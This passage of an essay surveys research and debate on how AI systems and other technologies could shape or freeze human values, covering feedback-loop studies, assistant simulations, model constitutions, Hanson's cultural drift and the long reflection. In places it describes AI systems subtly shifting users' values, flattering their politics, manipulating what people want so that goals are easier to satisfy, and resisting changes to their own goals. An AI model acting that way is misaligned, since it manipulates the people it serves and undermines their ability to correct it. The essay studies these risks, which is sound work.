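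The model may make this look easier than it is, because it assumes that nobody ever notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking would work against the loop, and that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. The model also concerns questions with a true answer. If moral realism is true, the model might describe a society becoming certain of a moral mistake. A subjectivist could use it only to predict that people's values would become more alike and harder to change.

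Qiu and colleagues also had 100 copies of a small language model play members of the public, with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised all their opinions. On each of four topics, nearly all the copies ended up close to one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and real people might not behave like a language model playing them.

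Their evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations that about 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages narrowed over time among users of GPT-4, but widened among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three updates they could study. When they analysed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, though only two results were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain why the drops happened. People might also ask a chatbot about fewer moral subjects without any change in what they value.

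A feedback loop can also form within a single conversation. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that models may adapt their political stance to the politics a user's wording or background suggests. The user would then hear her own views from a source she might consider impartial. This could make everyone more confident in their views while leaving society as divided as before.

### A simulation of personal assistants

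In July 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind published a model of a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*). In the model, four things change each person's values: chance, her neighbours' values, her own experience of which values work well in her circumstances, and her assistant's picture of what she used to value.

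Circumstances keep changing, so the assistant's picture of its user is always somewhat out of date, which slows the change in her values. With the paper's standard settings, the equation for one user puts her values 20 steps behind her circumstances without the assistant's influence and 40 steps behind with it. An assistant that learned five times as fast would reduce the 40-step delay to 24. If institutions also follow what people value, the assistants slow institutional change too.

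The same paper shows how a society's norms could converge on values that suit hardly anyone. Suppose one group does best with a value of +1 and an equally large group does best with −1. If people copy their neighbours much more than they learn from their own circumstances, everyone ends up near 0, which suits neither group. The pressure to conform comes from other people, not from the assistants. The result assumes that circumstances stay fixed, so each assistant eventually catches up with its user and stops influencing her values.

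AI can also produce a similar uniformity when a company gives every assistant the same built-in values. Tomašev and colleagues find that these values pull groups closer together even when people hardly influence one another. This case is closer to the present situation than one where everyone has a perfectly personal assistant, since millions of people use the same few models.

In the model, values are good when they fit a group's circumstances. By that standard, if an economy came to reward slavery, an assistant that kept its user opposed to slavery would be harming her. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. Their result is a reason to worry about assistants that slow social change, but only when the change is for the better.

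### Who chooses the models' values

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the character it wants its models to have in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves, because a system that talks to so many people could affect society far more than one person with the same opinions. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author of that version, and Carlsmith wrote parts of it.

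OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. It tells models not to steer users towards an agenda and to present the main views on contested questions fairly, but to say plainly that things like slavery and genocide are wrong. Few people today would object to that exception, but a company in 1750 would probably have put slavery among the contested questions. Even a rule of fairness therefore depends on somebody's judgement about which questions are still open.

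In China, the state sets some of the values that chatbots express. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system. China's politics textbooks have a similar aim, but a chatbot can also answer people's own questions, and can keep doing so long after they leave school.

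American companies have asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles, and later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution it used for Claude. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from various countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their judgements with its Model Spec, and changed some passages of the Spec.

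A random sample of a thousand people can estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points. But the companies decided which advice to follow from the people they consulted. American opinion is also a questionable guide to what a chatbot should tell people in Pakistan or Ghana.

The choice may matter more as chatbots become better at persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the best systems, the companies supplying those systems could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer organisations.

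### Whether AI character is an important lever

In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argues that the character of AI systems is one of the most important and neglected influences on the future. He expects AI to do more and more of the world's work, until choosing its character is like choosing the personality of the whole workforce, including the advisers of heads of state. Many people have no strong views on most questions and will let a trusted adviser guide them. Today's choices about AI character may also set a precedent for superintelligence, so he compares drafting an AI constitution to "writing instructions to god".

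MacAskill favors giving AI systems mild "prosocial drives", such as a tendency to mention how a plan would affect other people or to help users reflect on their own values. He doesn't want AI systems to promote a particular moral view, and he also rejects complete obedience, because a completely obedient AI would help with harmful tasks as readily as with useful ones. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports part of his case. If a chatbot with neutral instructions can still make people think more about their own success, its makers have some reason to check how it influences users and perhaps correct for it.

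Wiblin objects that many people would find such an assistant creepy. They might accept nudges from a system whose values they shared, but might refuse to use one trained by people with a very different philosophy. Companies that want customers are therefore limited in the character they can give their models. Users would soon switch to a rival, for example, if a chatbot lectured them about charity whenever they planned a holiday.

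Competition could weaken the lever even where a company has good intentions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and institutions that resist handing work over to AI will lose out to those that don't. A company might lose out in the same way if its model asked awkward moral questions while its rivals' models just did the job. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence culture and politics, so customers' tastes may partly reflect what the industry has encouraged them to want.

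User choice is also a weak check on influence that users don't notice. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, people found the chatbot set up to change their moral judgements about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Rahman and colleagues could not use people's opinions of the chatbot to predict whose priorities would shift. Customers who would abandon a chatbot that preaches have no reason to abandon one whose influence they can't see, and switching would not help much if every popular chatbot influenced values in the same direction.

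Market pressure has even less influence on how AI systems behave in rare situations, such as when an official asks for help ignoring an election result. MacAskill thinks some of the most important effects of AI character will come at moments like this. Most customers will never see how their chatbot would respond, so whether it refuses will depend largely on the few people who trained it.

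## Preserving present values, letting them change, or delaying the choice

People who train AI advisers, or who may one day edit children's temperaments, have to decide what to do about the values people already have. They could use the technology to protect those values, let them change, or delay any permanent decision until people have had much longer to think.

### Why someone might preserve present values

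Much of what people care about may exist only because conditions happen to favour it. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. In one scenario, minds that run on computers hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, because this is more efficient, until nobody conscious is left. In another, minds that only work outcompete minds that spend time on art, jokes and friendship.

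A small difference in growth rates would be enough to change a population's values. Suppose one mind in a thousand never plays, and such minds multiply 1 per cent faster each year than the rest. After a thousand years they would make up about 95 per cent of the population, although nobody had ever decided that play was worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, similarly warn that humanity might never choose its future. Even if nearly everyone held the same moral view, competition could produce a world none of them wanted.

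Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits help intelligent beings multiply. For instance, a government might tax minds that never play and subsidise those that do. His scenarios are possibilities rather than forecasts, and they require unregulated competition.

People who want to preserve their present values do not have to claim that those values are objectively correct. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy of emulated human brains, many of them happy to work almost all the time because employers copy the workers who feel that way. The blogger Scott Alexander admitted that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to such an economy. He said his own values might be provincial and arbitrary, but he would make great sacrifices to defend them anyway. A subjectivist can consistently take the same position.

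But preserving present values also steers moral development. Suppose the parliament in Rini's example permanently bans every edit to human temperament and has loyal machines enforce the ban. Its members might think they were leaving human nature alone. Their great-grandchildren, who might find jealousy pointless and want to be rid of it, could complain about them much as Lewis complained about the conditioners. The members could answer that every policy, including doing nothing, shapes later people somehow. That is true, but it applies to the ban too, so they have to show that present values deserve protection more than whatever would replace them.

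They would also have to decide whose values to protect, since Australians and Pakistanis disagree about whether children should learn obedience. One solution is to protect only broad capacities, such as consciousness, pity and enjoyment of other people's company, and leave opinions on matters such as divorce to later generations. This would guard against Bostrom's scenarios, and few later people would have reason to resent it. But a list short enough for nearly everyone to accept might omit something whose loss would ruin the rest, as Yudkowsky fears.

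### An AI that changes what people want

People who want to preserve present values might tell an AI system to satisfy human values and to learn the details by studying people. But people's values depend partly on their upbringing and experience, and a system powerful enough to do this would influence both. If a billion people each wanted a quiet beach to themselves, there would not be enough beaches. The system could disappoint most of them, or it could satisfy everyone by making films and school lessons that teach people to prefer crowded swimming pools.

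An AI system with a fixed goal usually has reason to resist changes to that goal, because with a different goal it would do less to achieve the present one. This doesn't protect people's present values if the system's goal is to satisfy whatever people want, because it can keep that goal while changing what they want. Simple wishes are the easiest to satisfy, so the system might encourage people to want some pleasure that a drug could supply.

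The makers of an AI system could tell it to follow the wishes people would have had if no AI had influenced them. But once AI systems had changed schools, jobs and entertainment, nobody could work out what those wishes would have been. The makers could instead choose the values of a particular year, such as the last one before powerful AI systems arrived. People in that year would have left plenty of records of what they wanted, but they would hardly have thought about copying minds or redesigning bodies, so their hasty opinions would settle some of the most important questions. Averaging people's values over a century would only slow down an AI system's manipulation of those values.

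A ban on terror, lies and addiction would prevent the worst ways of changing people's values, but gentler methods might still change them over several generations. The influence need not be deliberate. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested temporarily shifted people's priorities, although nobody had asked them to. An attempt to preserve human values could therefore end up replacing them, even while every survey showed that people were satisfied.

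### Successors who do not share our values

People who would let values change can point to the end of slavery, which someone preserving the values of 1750 might have prevented. Some of them expect and welcome much larger changes. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts two attitudes to the long-term future. On the view he calls "humanity forever", a great future must have recognisably human values, and a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if nothing in it were morally offensive. On the other view, a great future must differ radically from the present, in its values and perhaps in the kinds of beings who live in it. He cites Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" as one version of this view.

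Letting values change sounds less strange when we consider our own evolution. If our shrew-like ancestors in the Jurassic had been able to preserve their values, nobody would ever have written a poem. One reader of Hanson's blog asked whether those ancestors would consider us a success or a failure.

Still, anyone who calls a successor worthy needs a standard for judging it. If intelligence were enough, a brilliant machine that made only paperclips would qualify. Those who require consciousness or kindness want to preserve those traits, so the successor view differs from preservation mainly in how few present values its supporters want to keep.

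Moorhouse lists several reasons someone might be relaxed about values changing. She might trust the processes that guide the future to discover what is valuable, or to imitate the reflection she would have done herself. She might care mostly about her own part of the universe and be confident that the rest will avoid anything repugnant. Or other groups might be able to give her what she wants using few resources. He thinks the *Better Futures* essays make these positions harder to defend, but not hopeless. The first two reasons depend on convergence, which is doubtful. The others depend on groups leaving one another alone or making bargains.

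### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson doubts that unguided change will go well, but his reasons have little to do with whether later values are morally better. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can steer quickly enough for the bends and bumps ahead.

He worries about norms that people cannot easily change on their own, such as the age at which others expect them to marry. Businesses can try new methods separately and copy the ones that work, so he thinks technology is still improving fast. Shared norms are harder to improve because there have to be many societies with different norms, and those with harmful norms have to shrink or disappear.

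According to Hanson, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago. War, famine and disease often destroyed those that had adopted harmful customs, and their neighbours replaced them. Conditions also changed slowly, since the human population took about a thousand years to double. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, one elite culture influences the whole world, and cultures rarely die. Activists also push for big changes that mostly have nothing to do with helping a culture survive. *Our Slapdash Cultural Change* adds that people have no way to withdraw a bad cultural innovation, which has usually spread everywhere by the time they can see its consequences.

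Hanson expects norms to change at random, or to move back towards the habits of our foraging ancestors, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less work, religion and childbearing. A participant in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* took him to mean that a culture will become worse at getting whatever it values.

Hanson's clearest example is the falling birth rate. He thinks that if present trends continue, the world's population and economy will shrink and innovation will stop. Small religious groups that have many children, such as the Amish, could then dominate the world. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every twenty years would number about 13 billion after three centuries (400,000 × 2¹⁵). When a reader objected, Hanson said the projection was deliberately naive, though he still thought it more likely than any other specific scenario.

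Hanson's assumption that shared norms improve mainly because societies with bad ones fail is open to dispute. Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that selection is not needed to explain why cultural practices become well adapted, and one of Hanson's readers pointed out that slavery fell out of favour without its supporters dying out. If people can notice that a norm is harming them and drop it, weak selection is less alarming. The surveys that Jackson and Medvedev analysed also fit badly with a single world culture, since countries have grown further apart on sex, divorce and obedience, though elites may have become more alike than ordinary citizens have. Falling birth rates are Hanson's best evidence, because many governments have noticed them and few have reversed them.

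Richerson, Boyd and Efferson also want people to take control of cultural change, but they distrust natural selection. They argue that humans have evolved, culturally and perhaps genetically, to exploit resources for short-term gain, and that only deliberate policy can free people from blind selection. If they are right, stronger selection might make matters worse.

### Whether survival is a standard others could accept

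Hanson does not want drift to continue. He rejects a return to poverty, war and disease, which would restore selection but cause terrible harm. Splitting the world into many isolated groups would help, but he thinks it would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. The remaining option is what he calls an "end of culture", in which something other than natural selection largely directs cultural change. Hanson writes on his blog that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely without new ways to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation.

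Hanson's plan has three parts. First, people would learn how to manage a culture, perhaps by practising on companies. Second, they would set up governments that are better at achieving the goals people give them. One possibility is futarchy, his proposal that voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. Third, people would have to value their culture's survival, or something that depends on it. For example, they might aim to have a million people living in space as soon as possible, which a collapse of civilisation would delay.

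Hanson argues for survival on the grounds that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs those descendants to exist. This gives nearly everyone a reason to avoid customs that would end their society, but not a reason to adopt whichever customs would make it last longest. The Babyeaters began eating their children because it helped their tribes survive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out, but a Shaker could reasonably prefer a few faithful generations to a thousand unfaithful ones.

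Skinner also wanted to design cultures for survival. In *Skinner's One Ring To Rule Culture*, Hanson shares that goal but doubts Skinner's view that scientists could safely hold so much power. He admits that a great risk would remain even under futarchy. A reader replied that if saving Western culture meant discarding freedom and dignity, the result would no longer be Western culture.

People with different aims could probably accept survival as a limit on their choices, since they need their society to survive to pursue those aims. But if survival were the only aim, a government could justify any custom that kept the population growing, including slavery, which many people would consider worse than decline.

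### Waiting until people know more

Supporters of delay think nobody yet knows enough to make present values permanent or to give them up. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. In Ord's book *The Precipice*, this long reflection comes after humanity has made itself safe from extinction and before it tries to achieve its full potential.

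Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries, while MacAskill has talked of 10,000 years and even a million. If humanity lasts for a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001 per cent of its lifespan. A slave society that had waited that long might have noticed its mistake before making slavery permanent.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, proposes something more general: a viatopia, which is a society on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. MacAskill compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. A viatopia would have things that help with almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also organise debate so that better arguments win over time, and encourage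 people to reflect on their values. The long reflection is one form it could take.

MacAskill prefers this to designing a utopia, because utopias designed today would probably look abhorrent to our wiser descendants. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough. People facing many huge problems at once would still need a way to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI research to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

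The people who would have to organise the delay may not be capable of it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technology until they have gone through a long process of fixing themselves, which might fail. One flaw it lists is that people do not realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy. If so, they may also misjudge when they have thought for long enough.

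Even a short delay is hard to time. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant wanted to pause AI development immediately so that people could work on moral questions before they lost the chance to influence the first human-level systems. Another preferred an international pause two years later, guessing that it might be ten times as useful because AI could help with the work by then. But developers would make some of the important decisions during those two years.

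### Whether a world able to wait has already chosen

Hanson's main objection, in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, is that when many people change their habits in similar ways, the combined result after a few decades may be impossible to reverse without enormous effort. Avoiding irreversible change for centuries would therefore mean controlling ordinary choices too, which would take a much more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war. Ord had hoped that the bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough.

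Life under such a government would itself change people's values. Hanson expects them to get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. If twenty groups had to agree, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of consensus would be about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), and it would fall as people grew fonder of waiting.

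A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* suggested that the dispute is ultimately about values, because Hanson does not particularly want the future to be good by present human standards. This may explain why he sees so little benefit in waiting, but it does not answer his argument about enforcement, which someone who cared about present values could also make.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that people would have to make some of the biggest decisions before the reflection began. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create such a power is the sort of question people were supposed to reflect on first. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* mentions the same difficulty and suggests that security and reflection may not make sense as separate stages.

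Stocker also thinks somebody would be tempted to break the delay, for example to be the first to explore the galaxy. The more likely people think this is, the more reason each of them has to go first. Preventing it would require authoritarian institutions, and people ought to have thought about those beforehand too.

He considers one good reply, that the reflection might be very short. All the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. But people could make fatal mistakes before such a computer was built. Speed also wouldn't help much if the real difficulty were deciding what counts as good thinking.

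Supporters of delay could limit the ban to a few plainly irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies or editing every child. A weaker government could enforce that. But values would keep drifting during the delay, so the people who finally decided might share little with those who had planned it. If supporters tried to prevent the drift as well, Hanson's objection would apply in full. Viatopia avoids some of these problems because it does not require society to stop changing. But MacAskill wants its institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so people would have to settle on those institutions before doing most of the reflection that might have improved them.

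### Dividing the universe by agreement

All three options are more frightening if one set of values has to govern everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that groups could trade instead. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

Trade could achieve far more between groups that want very different amounts. In the earlier example, the majority takes the Milky Way for its common-sense utopia and a minority of total utilitarians takes every other reachable galaxy. If the minority starts with a right to 1 per cent of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies and nobody trades, it gets 1 per cent of what it hopes for, while the majority keeps billions of galaxies that it hardly wants. If they trade, the majority loses almost nothing, and the minority gets all but about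 one part in 20 billion of what it hopes for. In return, the minority could offer things that the majority wants sooner or closer to home, such as its share of the resources around the sun.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a similar proposal called Stratified Utopia. People would use nearby resources for family life, parties and sacred places, and distant ones for stranger projects. They might achieve about 99 per cent of what was possible for each kind of value, as long as neither kind determined how they divided the resources.

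Trade does much less for two groups that both want as much as possible of what they value. If one wants galaxies full of one kind of bliss and the other wants a different kind, every galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. Sometimes they could share. If one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could create beings who have both. But groups with very similar values may find it hardest to trade. For example, two people who worship different gods cannot combine their worship, although either could easily bargain with an environmentalist.

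Altruists would also have to compete with selfish people whose wants have no limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who always want more as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would still make up only about one in a hundred of those competing for the distant galaxies.

Delay might make these bargains harder to reach. People who still lack good houses and medicine might give up distant galaxies for very little. After centuries of wealth, more galaxies might be the only thing they still want. But people who gave up their claims while poor could later complain that the deal was unfair.

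Moorhouse thinks there may also be room for a deal between people who want humanity to last forever and people who want worthy successors. Humans might keep part of the universe and leave the rest to AI systems. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that AI systems much stronger than humans would need some reason to honour such a deal. If people could understand an AI system well enough to trust its promises, they could probably have built one that shared their values in the first place.

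### How threats could undo the gains

Groups that can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Alice threatens, as in the earlier example, to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, pays her. If he pays, she spends the money on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. In both cases Bob thinks the world is worse than it would have been without her, whereas an ordinary trade would leave them both better off.

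Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise splendid future. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources well and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If a given amount of resources can do as much harm as good, the future is worth 0.98 of what it might have been (0.99 − 0.01). But if the harm is a hundred times as great as the good those resources could have done, the future is slightly worse than nothing (0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01). Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up other good things.

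Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to people without such scruples. The unbreakable contracts that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope superintelligence will make possible would help people trade, but someone could also use one to prove that they would carry out a threat.

A court with authority over every group could punish anyone who made a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all groups would accept such a court, and those that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to refuse. The court would also need overwhelming power. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds the same problem in proposals to let people leave any society they dislike, because some authority has to protect the right to leave, and nobody can leave that authority.

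### What each answer risks if its supporters are wrong

If a society preserves its present values and they are wrong, it makes the mistake permanent, and the victims may be animals or digital minds that cannot complain. A simple subjectivist cannot be wrong about her present values, but a subjectivist who cares about her idealised values runs the same risk as everyone else.

Letting values change risks losing something good. Later people might never notice, since they would no longer value what was lost. They could still rediscover it by accident, unless the change had also removed everyone able to appreciate it, as in Bostrom's scenarios.

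Supporters of delay don't need to know which values are right, but their case depends on reflection improving values and on the delay eventually ending. If they are wrong, they may have created a permanent government for no benefit. If present values were already good, society loses only time by waiting, provided that those values survive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that present values have a 50 per cent chance of being good enough to keep, and unguided change has a 30 per cent chance of ending well. Suppose also that a long reflection has an 80 per cent chance of finding good values, and that the world has a 60 per cent chance of maintaining the delay safely and then ending it. Delay would succeed 48 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6), slightly less often than preservation. If the chance of managing the delay rose to 70 per cent, delay would succeed 56 per cent of the time and would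 be the best choice. Hanson's objection could therefore be decisive even for someone with great faith in reflection. Nobody has good evidence for any of these figures.

The comparison also treats every failure as equally bad. A permanent ban on torture would do little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary, while a permanent list of everything that makes life worth living could exclude most of what later generations might have discovered. So a society need not treat all its values the same way. The parliament in Rini's example could permanently forbid edits that make children enjoy cruelty, let attitudes to music change freely, and postpone the edit for trust until it knew how to reverse it.
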